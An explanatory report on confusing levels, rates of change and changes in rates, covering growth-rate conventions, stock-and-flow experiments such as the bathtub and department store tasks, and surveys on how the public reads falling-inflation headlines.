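# Confusion between levels and rates of change in AI-written forecasts and analysis, and how to detect it

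## Levels, rates of change and changes in the rate

A statement about a trend can describe how large something is, how fast it is changing, or whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. Ordinary English uses the same few words for all three. "Inflation is down" describes how fast prices are rising, but it is easily misread as saying that prices have fallen. "Growth is slowing" may be true, in percentage terms, of a company that gains more customers each year than it did the year before. A person who takes such a sentence in one sense and reasons from it in another can reach a badly wrong conclusion even when every figure is correct.

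People confused levels with rates of change long before computers wrote prose. The mistake matters for AI because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write forecasts, economic commentary and data summaries, and a paragraph that contains the mistake can read as smoothly as one that doesn't. Detecting it starts with defining a level, a rate of change and a change in the rate.

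### The terms in words and symbols

A level, written x, is the size of a quantity at a given time, such as a price index of 120 or a firm's 273 customers. The rate of change, x′, is how much the level changes per unit of time, such as 63 customers a year. The growth rate, x′/x, is the rate of change divided by the level, usually given as a percentage per period. A change in the rate is a rise or fall in either the rate of change or the growth rate. For the rate of change, it is written x″.

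According to *Growth rates versus levels*, a primer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, levels are suited to comparing things of similar size and growth rates to comparing things of different size. In its employment example, the United States gained about 7.2 million jobs in 2021 and Texas gained about 759,000, so the national rate of change was more than nine times as large. But Texas had the higher growth rate, 6.1% against 5.1%. Over the next two years, Texas employment kept rising while both its yearly gain and its growth rate shrank, so headlines about rising employment and a hiring slowdown would both have been accurate.

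A claim about a level has order 0, a claim about a rate of change or a growth rate has order 1, and a claim about a change in one of those rates has order 2. An order error is reading, stating or using a claim of one order as if it were a claim of another. A claim's order depends on the base quantity, so people need to agree on that first. Inflation is the growth rate of the price level, so "inflation is 4%" has order 1 if the base quantity is the price level and order 0 if it is inflation. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a period, is already an amount per period, but economists usually treat it as the level and talk about its growth.

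Take a firm that starts with 100 customers and has 150, 210 and 273 at the end of the next three years.

| Year | Customers (level) | Gain on the year before | Growth rate | Change in the gain | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | | |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 50% | | |
| 2 | 210 | 60 | 40% | +10 | −10 points |
| 3 | 273 | 63 | 30% | +3 | −10 points |

Two analysts with the same data could disagree about whether this firm's growth is slowing. It is slowing if "growth" means the growth rate, which has dropped from 50% to 30%, but not if it means the number of customers gained each year, which has risen from 50 to 63.

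The gain rises while the growth rate falls because the growth rate is the gain divided by the starting level, and the starting level grew faster than the gain. Between year 1 and year 2, the gain rose by 20%, from 50 to 60, while the starting level rose by 50%, from 100 to 150. The growth rate therefore fell from 50% to 40%, a ratio of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. In symbols, the derivative of the growth rate x′/x is x″/x − (x′/x)², which can be negative while x″ is positive.

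Growth is slowing in both senses when the yearly gain falls along with the growth rate. If last year's growth rate was g, this year's gain is smaller than last year's only if the new rate is below g/(1 + g). After a year at 40%, the threshold is 28.6%, so growth of 30% still brought a larger gain. After a year at 30%, the threshold is 23.1%, so a further drop to 20% would bring a smaller gain of about 55 new customers, and both analysts would say that growth was slowing.

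### The forms that analysts use

Statistical agencies publish figures at intervals, so in practice differences stand in for derivatives. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007), from an intergovernmental organisation that compiles economic statistics, sets out standard names and formulas. For a monthly series whose value in month t is Mₜ, the main ones are these:

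| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Month-on-previous-month change | Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ |
| Month-on-previous-month growth rate | Mₜ/Mₜ₋₁ − 1 |
| Year-on-year change | Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁₂ |
| Year-on-year growth rate | Mₜ/Mₜ₋₁₂ − 1 |
| Annualised growth rate | (Mₜ/Mₜ₋₁)¹² − 1 |

The terms vary by field. The OECD uses "rate of change" to mean the growth rate and "change" to mean the simple difference, whereas in physics "rate of change" means the derivative x′.

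Monthly and yearly growth rates for the same series can differ. Suppose prices rise by 1% a month for six months and then stay flat for six. At the end of the year, the year-on-year growth rate is 6.2% and the monthly rate is zero, so "inflation is about 6%" and "prices have stopped rising" are both true.

Annualising converts growth over a short period into the growth a full year at that pace would bring. In the worked example in the Dallas Fed's *Annualizing data*, Texas employment grew by 0.92% over the first five months of a year and by 0.22% in July. July's growth was faster at an annual rate, at 2.67% compared with 2.22% for the five months. Annualising also magnifies irregularities, which is why the OECD advises against using annualised rates as headline figures. For example, a one-off monthly rise of 1% becomes 12.7% when annualised.

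Readers still often see quarterly growth given at an annual rate. In a 1972 statement on the economy, hosted by the American Presidency Project, President Nixon said US output grew at an annual rate of 9.4% in the second quarter. Output in those three months grew by about 2.3%. A single publisher may use both conventions. According to the OECD's economics glossary, quarterly growth in its GDP press releases is not annualised, while growth figures in its *Economic Outlook* are at annual rates unless otherwise mentioned. Growth in the same quarter can therefore appear as 0.7% in a press release and 2.8% in the *Economic Outlook*.

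The average growth rate over several periods depends on the formula used. Three of the formulas in the OECD handbook use only the first and last values. For the firm that grew from 100 to 273 customers, the arithmetic formula (the average gain as a share of the starting level) gives 57.7% a year, the geometric formula (the constant yearly rate that leads from 100 to 273) gives 39.8%, and the exponential formula (the same, but with continuous compounding) gives 33.5%. A fourth, the least-squares growth rate, fits a trend line to the logarithms of all the values and also gives 39.8% here. All four reduce the period to one number, so none shows that the growth rate fell every year.

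Percentage changes in percentages are easy to misread. *Percentages and percentage points*, style guidance from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), explains that a value of 10% becomes 9% if it falls by one percentage point, but 9.9% if it falls by 1%. The drop in the firm's growth rate from 40% to 30% is ten percentage points, or 25%. A careless reader of "growth fell 25%" may well think that the firm lost a quarter of its customers. The ONS guidance is itself unclear in one sample sentence, where a sector "grew by 0.7 percentage points". That would make sense for the sector's share of the economy or its growth rate, but not for its output.

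The word "rate" does not indicate the order of a claim. The OECD handbook cautions that people also use the word for ordinary percentages. The unemployment rate, for example, is the share of the labour force without work, so it is a level (order 0). "The unemployment rate fell" is therefore a claim of order 1, meaning that a smaller share of the labour force is out of work. "The inflation rate fell" has the same grammar, but it is a claim of order 2 about prices, which may well have risen.

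The handbook describes work at Statistics Netherlands on how press releases should report changes in growth rates. The statisticians preferred "higher" and "lower" for year-on-year rates, because "increased" might suggest that the index had never fallen in the months between. They kept "increased" and "decreased" for month-on-month rates, which have no months in between.

### Stocks, flows and bridging premises

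Many levels are stocks, amounts that build up over time, and the flows are the rates at which something fills and drains them. Gonçalves (2011), in *Dynamics of Stocks-and-Flows*, gives a list of pairs that draws on the work of John Sterman, who studies how people understand such systems: wealth and income, a balance sheet and a cash flow statement, the water in a bathtub and the flow from the faucet. One equation ties each pair together:

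x(T) = x(0) + the sum of net flows between time 0 and time T

Net flow is inflow minus outflow. If it is constant, the change in the stock is the net flow multiplied by the elapsed time, which is how MIT OpenCourseWare teaches it to beginners. The stock rises as long as the net flow is positive, which a text from James Madison University illustrates with a bathtub. The water keeps rising while someone slowly closes the tap, and it peaks when the inflow has dropped to match the drain. Likewise, a government that cuts its annual deficit from 100 billion to 60 billion still adds 60 billion to its debt that year.

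The equation also shows what extra fact an argument needs to move validly from one order to another. This fact is called a bridging premise.

| From | To | Bridging premise |
|---|---|---|
| A level | A rate of change | The level at another date, and the time between the two |
| A rate of change | A later level | The starting level, and every net flow up to the later date |
| A rate of change | A growth rate | The level to divide by |
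| A change in the rate | A later rate | The starting rate, and any further changes |
| A change in the rate | A later level | The starting level, the starting rate, and any further changes |

People most easily skip the bottom row, and the firm's figures show why it calls for both a starting level and a starting rate. The firm's yearly gain rose by 10 and then by 3. Those changes fit a firm that starts with 100 customers and gains 50 in the first year, which brings it to 273 after three years. They fit equally well a firm that starts with 200 customers and loses 50 in the first year. Its losses then shrink to 40 and 37, so its customer count falls to 150, 110 and 73. Both firms have the same changes in the rate, but one has nearly tripled its customers and the other has lost most of them.

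Physics teachers see students leave out the starting level. ComPADRE's *Values, change, and rates of change*, a page for a university science course, warns students against writing d = vt (distance equals velocity times time) and has them write Δx = vΔt instead. Velocity relates a change in position to a change in time, so it gives a position only when the starting point is also known. In the teachers' experience, confusing a quantity, its change and its rate of change causes a large number of errors, "both calculational and conceptual", and students who have read the warning carefully will still make the mistake many times. The page gives no count of these errors.

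Even a full record of payments may not account for the whole change in a stock. The UN Statistics Division's draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for a country's books, describes stocks as the accumulated result of past transactions "and other flows", which can be large. In the balance-sheet identity, a change in stocks equals transactions plus holding gains and losses plus other changes in volume (van de Ven, 2022). A household that neither bought nor sold a share all year may be much richer at the end of it because share prices rose. Adding only its purchases and sales to the correct starting level would give the wrong figure for its wealth.

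### Equivocation, misreading, misstatement and loose wording

An equivocation is an argument in which one word carries two meanings and the conclusion depends on the switch. Here is one about the firm with 273 customers:

- Growth is down this year.
- A firm whose growth is down has fewer customers to serve.
- So this firm can manage with fewer support staff.

The first premise is true of the growth rate, which fell from 40% to 30%. The second is plausible only if "growth is down" means the number of customers has dropped. If the phrase has the same meaning in both premises, one of them is false. The firm has 63 more customers than a year ago, so it has no reason here to lay anyone off.

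A subtler version switches between two rates, the percentage growth rate and the yearly gain. An analyst at the end of year 2, having seen growth fall from 50% to 40%, might write that growth is slowing, so the firm will gain fewer than 60 customers next year. The conclusion would follow if the growth rate were about to drop below 28.6%, but the analyst did not give that premise. Strictly speaking, this is a close relative of the order error and not an instance of it, since "the growth rate is falling" and "the yearly gain is falling" are both claims of order 2. It does the same kind of damage, though, and it again lacks a fact about the level.

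A reader can confuse a level with a rate of change even when the text is correct. For example, a statistics office reports that inflation fell from 5% to 4%, and a shopper wrongly concludes that prices fell. Surveys on inflation test for this mistake, but checking the report's text would not reveal it.

A writer's misstatement is an error in the text itself, whether or not anyone argues from it. "Prices fell by one percentage point" would misstate the same release. Careful people make such errors too. One passage of the OECD handbook describes arithmetic growth as growth rates or changes that increase "by a constant amount in each succeeding time period", and adds that the result is a straight line. If the yearly change kept increasing by a constant amount, the line would curve upwards. In arithmetic growth, the amount added to the level stays constant, as the handbook correctly states in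 its table of growth-rate terms two pages later.

A checker can find a misstatement by comparing a sentence with the data, but has to compare sentences with one another to find an equivocation, because each sentence may be true in some sense. Both are easier to find when the writer has stated which quantity, period and rate the claim concerns.

Some wording is merely loose. In August 2013 two economists wrote in the *New York Times* of what happens "as the rate of acceleration of innovation increases". *Is the derivative a rhetorical intensifier?*, a post on the blog Math with Bad Drawings, describes how the mathematician Stephen Pollock counted the derivatives in that phrase. If T is the level of technology, innovation is T′, its acceleration is T‴, the rate of that acceleration is the fourth derivative, and for that rate to increase the fifth must be positive. One of the economists replied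 that they had used the terms "as intensifiers". A commenter on the post then argued that "rate of" adds no derivative and that "acceleration of innovation" is the second derivative of technology, much as "acceleration of speed" would be the second derivative of position. The blogger came to think that the phrase can be read Pollock's way but doesn't have to be. Most readers would have understood that technology is advancing faster and faster, and the looseness would do harm only if a number or a forecast depended on how many derivatives were meant.

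A well-known joke about President Nixon, which goes back to the mathematician Hugo Rossi, raises the same doubt. Rossi wrote that in the fall of 1972 Nixon "announced that the rate of increase of inflation was decreasing", and that this was the first time a sitting president had used the third derivative to argue for re-election. Division by Zero's *calculus in politics* (2008) quotes the remark in full, and Today in Science History's *Hugo Rossi Quotes* places it on page 1108 of the October 1996 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, in the editorial "Mathematics Is an Edifice, Not a Toolbox".

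Rossi counted the derivatives correctly for the words as given. Inflation is the first derivative of the price level, its rate of increase is the second, and a decrease in that rate is a claim about the third. But Nixon may not have used those words, and Rossi gives only a season for the remark, without identifying a speech. In the 1972 statement that the American Presidency Project hosts, Nixon made a second-derivative claim, that the inflation rate had come down from 4.4% to 2.9% in a year. That is also a more favorable claim, because inflation is still rising when its increase is merely slowing. Rossi may have had another occasion in mind, or may have taken a loose phrase literally. President Reagan used such a phrase in October 1982, when he told reporters that "the rate of increase in inflation for September" was in and then gave the inflation rate itself, 4.8% for the year so far, according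 to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1982).

### Neighbouring errors

Arithmetic mistakes are different from confusing levels with rates. Someone who adds the firm's growth rates of 50%, 40% and 30% to get total growth of 120% has understood that they are growth rates but combined them wrongly. The rates compound, so the customer base grew by 173%.

A forecast can also be wrong without containing an order error. An analyst who predicted 35% growth for year 3 would have expected about 284 customers, but the actual number was 273. Conversely, an analyst who reasoned that customer numbers would fall because growth was down might be right by luck if a rival opened next door. Scoring forecasts against outcomes will therefore miss some order errors and penalise many forecasts that contain none.

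Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast compound growth adds up, is the related error that is hardest to distinguish from this confusion. Told that 100 customers will grow by 50% a year for three years, a person with this bias might guess 250, when the answer is about 338. The person may know that 50% is a growth rate and still underestimate the compounding. But someone who took "50% a year" to mean 50 customers a year, confusing a growth rate with a constant rate of change, would also answer 250, so the guess alone doesn't show which error was made. Asking how many customers the firm gains in the second year can help. A person who answers 75 understands the growth rate and is probably struggling with the compounding, while one who answers 50 may have misunderstood what the percentage refers to.

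## Experiments in which people infer a total from its inflows and outflows

To test whether people confuse a level with a rate of change, some researchers show them how fast something fills and drains and ask how much is in it. Well over a thousand people have been asked such questions. The answers require little more than addition and subtraction, yet people with degrees in engineering and mathematics get many of them wrong.

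### The bathtub tasks

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, tested students at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Almost all had taken calculus, and more than half had first degrees in engineering, computing, mathematics or science. Some students saw a graph of the flows into and out of a bathtub that held 100 litres at the start, and drew the amount of water over the next 16 minutes. Others got the same figures as dollars entering and leaving a company's account.

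In the easier version, the drain took 50 litres a minute throughout, while the tap alternated between 75 litres a minute for four minutes and 25 for the next four. The water in the tub rose steadily from 100 litres to 200, then fell steadily back to 100, and so on. Booth Sweeney and Sterman checked 182 drawings against seven criteria, and the average drawing met 77% of them. A fifth of the students did not show the water rising whenever more flowed in than out. About one in nine drew the amount of water jumping suddenly, as the inflow did, even though it could only change gradually.

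In the harder version, the inflow fell from 100 litres a minute to zero over four minutes, then climbed back over the next four. The water rises for the first two minutes, while the inflow is still above the outflow of 50, and peaks at 150 litres. The average score among 150 students was 48%, and fewer than half showed the water rising whenever inflow exceeded outflow. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) reports that only 36% of the students drew a correct path, even with generous marking. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the right equations for the total but then drew a curve unrelated to them.

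Booth Sweeney and Sterman also asked 225 students to draw the production of a factory that keeps 50,000 units in its warehouse. Orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 a week and production takes four weeks to catch up, so the warehouse loses 4,000 units. To replace them, the factory must make more than 11,000 a week for a while. Only 44% of the students drew production rising above orders. Most assumed that matching the new order rate would also restore the inventory, so they drew production rising to 11,000 a week and staying there. That stops the loss but leaves the warehouse permanently 4,000 units short.

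### The department store task

Students might fail the bathtub task because they can't read or draw graphs, so Sterman devised a question that tests graph reading separately from inferring the total. Students see a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store in each of 30 minutes. They say in which minute the most people entered, the most left, the most were in the store and the fewest were in the store. Of 172 Sloan students, 94% correctly identified when the most people entered and left, but only 42% identified when the most were in the store, and 30% when the fewest were.

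In *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) made a 12-minute version for a later experiment. It is short enough to work through by hand.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net inflow | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
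| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

Through minute 6, more people enter the store than leave each minute, so the number inside rises. In minute 7, eight enter and eight leave, and from minute 8 more leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest around minute 7, where the curves for people entering and leaving cross on a graph. The number of people in the store at the start doesn't affect when the peak occurs, because changing it would shift every total equally.

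The number of people in the store rises once and then falls, so the store must be emptiest at either the start or the end. It gains 12 people before the curves cross and loses 24 afterwards, so it is emptiest at the end, minute 12. In Sterman's 30-minute original, the curves cross at minute 13. The losses after that are also twice the gains before it, so the store is emptiest at minute 30.

The most common wrong answer for the fullest minute is the minute with the largest net inflow. In the original this is minute 8, and Cronin and colleagues found that 29% of a baseline group of 173 students chose it. Only 3.5% chose minute 4, when the most people entered. The students who chose minute 8 had evidently noticed that people were leaving as well as entering, but they mistook the minute when the total was rising fastest for the minute when it was highest. This is an order error in the strict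 sense, because it treats a rate as a level. In the short version, the same mistake gives minute 2, when the store has gained six people and is about to gain six more. When asked for the emptiest minute, 30% chose the one with the largest net outflow.

The baseline group scored 44% and 31% on the two questions about the total. It is probably the same class as Sterman's group, marked again, because its size, setting and results are so similar, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

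Cronin and colleagues use the term "stock-flow failure" for the general difficulty people have inferring a total from its flows. Many of the wrong answers follow what they call the "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a total should move as its flow moves. The heuristic sometimes works, such as when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the total eventually grows at the same rate. Many economic series have grown roughly this way for decades. The US federal deficit and the national debt, for example, had a correlation of 0.80 between 1950 and 2005, so someone who expected the debt to follow the deficit would often have been right. The heuristic fails when the flow levels off or turns down, which is when commentators are most likely to write about a slowdown.

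### Graph reading, context, motivation and mental capacity

People might fail the original task because the graph's 60 data points overload their memory, or because they find any graph confusing. To test both explanations, Cronin and colleagues gave 271 Sloan students the 12-minute figures as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or a paragraph of text. The share who found the fullest minute was 52% with the line graph, 69% with the bar chart, 54% with the table and 47% with the text. The line-graph score was 8 points above the 44% for the original, a gap that chance could easily produce with 63 students. Simplifying the task may help a little, but about half of the students still got it wrong.

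People given the numbers in a paragraph of text, the version closest to a written report, often couldn't work out the total either, but they tended to make a different mistake. Among students who misidentified the minute when the total was highest, 44% of those with the line graph chose the minute with the largest net inflow, compared with 6% of those with the text. About half of the text readers who got it wrong said that nobody could determine the answer. Choosing the minute of fastest growth thus seems to depend a good deal on seeing a peak.

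An unfamiliar setting doesn't appear to be the cause. Cronin and colleagues showed 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University the original curves, described as shoppers, water in a bathtub or the speeds of two cars, where the total is the distance between the cars. The bathtub group did no better than the store group at finding the maximum (23% against 22%), but each group had only 13 to 18 people, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. In a larger test, reported in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007), some of the 81 students saw a personal bank account instead of a store, and this made no significant difference either.

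Motivating students to try harder also didn't help much. Cronin and Gonzalez told some of their students that researchers would inspect each answer and compare the university with other highly ranked schools, but scores did not improve. Cronin and colleagues used a stronger incentive with 32 undergraduates at George Mason University, who could leave as soon as all four answers were right but otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute, compared with 19% of 37 students who had no such incentive. The experimenter then marked wrong answers without explaining them and let the students try again. Scores rose gradually over several attempts and levelled off at 81% for the fullest minute and 84% for the emptiest. Some of that rise may have come from students ruling out wrong minutes rather than understanding the problem. Many students expressed disbelief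 when told their answers were wrong.

Cronin and colleagues gave 37 George Mason undergraduates a warm-up exercise that is the purest test of whether people confuse a level with a rate. Ten people a minute enter an empty store and five leave, for five minutes, and the student writes down how many are inside each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow. The researchers wanted to see whether the exercise would remind students of something they already knew before they tried a harder question, which asked them to find the minute when a store was fullest. The warm-up may have helped somewhat, since 27% answered the harder question correctly, against 8% of similar students who had not done the warm-up, a difference just short of statistical significance. Everyone who succeeded was among the 19 students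 who had done the warm-up correctly, and even in that group only 53% succeeded.

In the last of these experiments, 282 Sloan students each drew the number of people in the store for one of eight pairs of inflows and outflows. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, but the share ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net inflow.

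In one of the eight pairs, the inflow falls steadily but stays above the outflow until the end, so the number of people keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Of the students who saw this pair, 44% drew the wrong path. A third of those, or about 15% of the group, drew the number falling, which is the same mistake as arguing that slowing growth means a shrinking total. Nearly half of the wrong drawings were straight rising lines, which have the right direction and miss only the slowdown.

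Cronin and Gonzalez suggest that people treat the total as inflow minus outflow and forget to add what was already there, which is a more specific explanation than the correlation heuristic. In one of their experiments, 30 students misidentified the minute when the total was highest, and 25 of them chose the minute with the largest net inflow, as this explanation predicts. Physics students leave out the same bridging premise, a starting level, when they write d = vt.

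### How much of the error comes from the question

Cronin and Gonzalez suspected that the graph in the department store task misdirects attention because it shows the flows but not the total. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, go much further, arguing that most people understand accumulation well enough and that the questionnaire misleads them. In their view, the two easy questions about entering and leaving lead people to look for peaks, which stand out on the jagged curves. A box marked "Can't be determined" suggests that the problem may have no answer. The question about the emptiest minute requires comparing two areas, which may reduce people's confidence in their other answers.

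They tested this with reworded versions at the Helsinki University of Technology, mostly on engineering students.

| Change to the task | People | Fullest minute correct | Emptiest minute correct | Original task in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first when the number of people rose and when it fell; smooth curves; no flow questions; no box | 32 | 88% | 72% | 41% and 24% |
| The same, with the original jagged curves | 63 | 90% | 76% | Not given |
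| Jagged curves, with rising and falling as two separate questions | 113 | 58% | 48% or 57% | 57% and 48% |
| Leaves out the question on the emptiest minute | 52 | 69% | Not asked | 44% |
| Leaves out that question and asks for a written explanation | 51 | 55% | Not asked | 44% |
| Adds only a request for a written explanation | 50 | 70% | 50% | 44% and 31% |

The manuscript gives two different figures for the emptiest minute in the version with two separate questions, but neither is significantly better than the figure for the original version.

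The large effect in the first row undermines the claim that educated people lack the concept, but it doesn't show that they would use it unaided. Asking when the number rose and when it fell gives people the first step of the solution, because the number is highest when it stops rising and starts to fall. The original task tests whether people think of that step themselves, as an analyst writing about hiring or debt has to do.

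The gains are also inconsistent. When Hämäläinen and colleagues split the helpful question in two, about three-quarters of people correctly said when the number rose and when it fell, but only 58% identified the minute when it was highest, no better than with the original wording. Asking people to write down their reasoning, which should encourage analytical thinking, clearly improved scores in one version but not significantly in another. Scores on the original version ranged from 41% to 57% across groups at the same university, so comparisons across experiments are unreliable.

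This objection doesn't explain some of the errors. The students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 saw two flat lines, with no peaks to distract them, no box to tick and no earlier questions about flows. The students who drew paths for the bathtub or the store also had no box to tick and no earlier questions about flows, and nearly half of the 282 drawings for the store were wrong.

Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested whether the shape of the curves affects how well people answer. They recruited 957 people online and made 18 versions of the graph, varying where the curves cross, which of the two areas between them was larger, and by how much. People judged correctly which area was larger about 98% of the time. But only 18% found the minute with the most people inside and 13% the minute with the fewest, and no feature of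 the graph made a significant difference. The participants had less education than the MIT students and earned 50 cents each, so low effort may explain part of the poor result. But low effort can't easily explain all of it, because the same people scored above 90% on the questions about entering and leaving.

The wording of the questions may still help. Gonzalez and colleagues report that Fischer and Gonzalez found in 2016 that people did better when the questions emphasised the overall trend rather than a single minute. People also did better after a preliminary exercise that directed their attention to a whole picture instead of its details.

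There is less evidence on training. Sterman writes that people can learn to handle stocks and flows with practice and simulators, but gives no scores from before and after training. In the factory task, students who had played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, averaged 46%, compared with 33% for the rest. Booth Sweeney and Sterman attribute this to players remembering that production swings up and down in the game. Players drew a similar swing, which earned them marks for showing production rise above orders, but they were not significantly better at making the units gained match the units lost. Training in science and mathematics had no consistent effect across the three tasks.

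These results suggest that, without prompting, about half of highly trained students fail to identify the minute when the total is highest. With the most helpful wording, about one in ten still fails, and about one in four fails to identify the minute when the total is lowest. The online results suggest that far more people in the general population, perhaps four in five, fail to identify the highest total without prompting. Researchers still dispute how much of the difference between prompted and unprompted scores reflects knowledge that people have but don't use.

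### Emissions and carbon dioxide

Sterman and Booth Sweeney asked the same kind of question about climate change. Emissions add to the stock of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and natural processes, such as uptake by plants and oceans, reduce it. At the time, emissions were roughly twice natural removal. If removal stayed the same, the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising until emissions had fallen by about half, just as a government's debt keeps rising when it reduces its deficit without eliminating it.

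In their 2007 study, as Cronin and colleagues summarise it, the "vast majority of adults" thought that concentrations follow the same pattern as emissions. These adults concluded that the concentration could level off while emissions still exceeded removal. In this report's terms, they took a claim that a rate had stopped rising to mean that the level had too. Sterman reports that in the pair's earlier study, in 2002, the mistake was widespread even among people who had read that emissions were about double the natural uptake, so not knowing that fact doesn't explain it.

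The climate question is a less clean test than the department store question, because people's beliefs about the climate can also affect their answers. But it is closer to the reasoning that a policy report requires, and the error leads people to conclude wrongly that stable emissions would stabilise the atmosphere. According to Sterman, Austrian university students, MBA students at the University of Chicago and second-year students at the California Institute of Technology have also done poorly on tasks of this kind.

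### Analysts, officials and written work

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or online workers. The closest thing to a sample of working professionals is the 11% to 16% of students tested by Booth Sweeney and Sterman who were on one-year executive programmes. These were typically mid-career managers with long business experience. Scores did not differ significantly between degree programmes on any of the tasks. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't prevent these errors, because only about 24 such managers did the harder bathtub task.

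Booth Sweeney and Sterman answer the complaint that laboratory puzzles are artificial by arguing that managers, planners and epidemiologists have to draw conclusions about totals from graphs, spreadsheets and text. This is a good defence of the materials but not of the working conditions. Unlike the participants, an analyst can add up the flows in a spreadsheet, has more than ten minutes and can often look up the total. Someone writing about employment, for example, doesn't have to infer the number of people in work from hires and departures.

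On the other hand, participants in these experiments answer direct questions about the total, which at least draw their attention to it, whereas a writer can switch from describing growth to describing size without noticing. Because these differences affect the error rate in opposite directions, nobody can convert a failure rate on the department store task into an error rate for published reports. Estimating that rate would require counting how many claims about trends in a sample of real reports confuse a level with a rate.

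Booth Sweeney and Sterman say there is "abundant evidence" that sophisticated policymakers make the same errors, but they describe only one case. US government surveys showed a sharp drop, starting around the late 1980s, in the number of people who had ever used cocaine. That total grows when people try the drug for the first time and shrinks only when past users die. In 1993 the modeller J. Homer showed that the total could not have fallen as fast as reported, even if nobody had tried cocaine for the first time in those years. Homer estimated that the true number was still growing and would pass 60 million by 1995, compared with a government estimate of about 25 million. The administration at the time had cited the surveys as a sign that its drug policy was working.

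The survey figures were wrong, and officials failed to compare the total with the flows that could have changed it. The case doesn't show that any official mistook a flow for a stock. Homer asked what would have had to happen for the reported total to be true, and a death rate was enough to show that the total was impossible.

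## Surveys on inflation and prices, and experiments on framing

In the department store task, people have to work out a total from flows. Readers of inflation news often need an extra step, because a headline about falling inflation reports a change in a rate, and they have to work out from it what has happened to prices.

### What people make of a fall from 10.1% to 6.1%

In August 2022 the polling firm YouGov showed people in the UK the headline "the inflation rate has fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%" and asked what it meant for prices. Runge, da Silva Gomes and Hughes report in *Falling Inflation, Tight Labour Market, and Recessions* that 50% understood that prices were still rising, but more slowly, while 36% thought they had fallen. The wording was close to headlines that British media had already run.

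Suppose the two figures are a year apart and a basket of shopping costs £100 at the start. After a year of 10.1% inflation, it costs £110.10. The next year's 6.1% applies to that higher price, so the basket then costs £116.82. Its price still rose in the second year, by £6.72 compared with £10.10 in the first.

Respondents could choose between four statements about prices. Stack Data Strategy's *Flawed but improving?*, which describes a later survey that reused the question, lists the statements and shows how Stack's analysts grouped them. The second column shows what the basket would cost after the second year if each statement were true.

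| Statement | Cost of the basket | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are still rising, but only by 6.1% | £116.82 | Rising |
| Prices are still rising, but only by 4.0% | £114.50 | Rising |
| Prices have fallen by 4.0% | £105.70 | Falling |
| Prices have fallen by 6.1% | £103.38 | Falling |

The grouping probably explains why another account of the 2022 survey gives a lower score. An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that 44% answered correctly, counting only people who chose a rise of 6.1%. Another 6% of the public presumably chose a rise of 4.0%. If so, 50% knew that prices were still rising, including the 44% who also knew how fast.

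The 4.0 is the difference between the two inflation rates in percentage points. Respondents who chose a rise or a fall of 4.0% mistook the change in the rate for the rate itself, which is an order error. According to the Cato Institute article, most of the 36% chose the fall of 4.0%. Together, the two groups make up about a quarter of the sample, possibly more.

The headline is ambiguous because it gives no dates. Statisticians publish a new yearly rate every month, and the rate falls whenever prices rise by less in the latest month than they did in the same month a year earlier. Prices can still be rising when this happens, as ONS's blog post *Inflation* (2022) explained on the day the UK rate fell from 11.1% to 10.7%. But a yearly rate can also fall because prices have just dropped. If it went from 10.1% to 6.1% in a single month, and prices had been flat in that month the year before,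 then prices fell by 3.6% in the latest month. Few respondents are likely to have reasoned this way, but adding "than a year ago" to the answers would remove the ambiguity.

Stack Data Strategy put the question to people in 15 countries in September 2023. In the UK, 55% said that prices were rising and 24% that they were falling. Wrong answers were less common than in 2022, but the share of people who gave neither answer grew more (from 14% to 21%) than the share who answered correctly. Different firms ran the two surveys, which may account for some of the change.

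The results only partly support the idea that people learn what inflation means by living with it. Understanding was very high in Argentina, where inflation was close to 100%, but comparatively very low in Nigeria, which had the second-highest inflation of the 15 countries, at about 20%. People who read the headline correctly did not make better forecasts. In Japan and the UK, they were less likely than the sample as a whole to expect inflation in line with official forecasts.

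A third British survey, YouGov's *How well do Britons understand inflation*, used different wording and got much the same result. When told that inflation had fallen to 3.2% in March 2024, 52% of people correctly said that prices were rising more slowly, and about three in ten thought that prices were falling. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Of the 77% who said they understood inflation well, 40% got the question wrong or didn't know the answer.

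*Public Understanding of Economics and Economic Statistics After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (da Silva Gomes, 2023) recommends saying "prices are still going up, just not as quickly" instead of "a fall in the inflation rate". The recommended wording states the direction of prices, so readers don't have to infer it.

### Confusion or dislike of high prices

Many people go on complaining about inflation after it has fallen. They may understand the figures and still be angry about the level of prices, though commentators are quick to assume they have confused that level with its rate of change.

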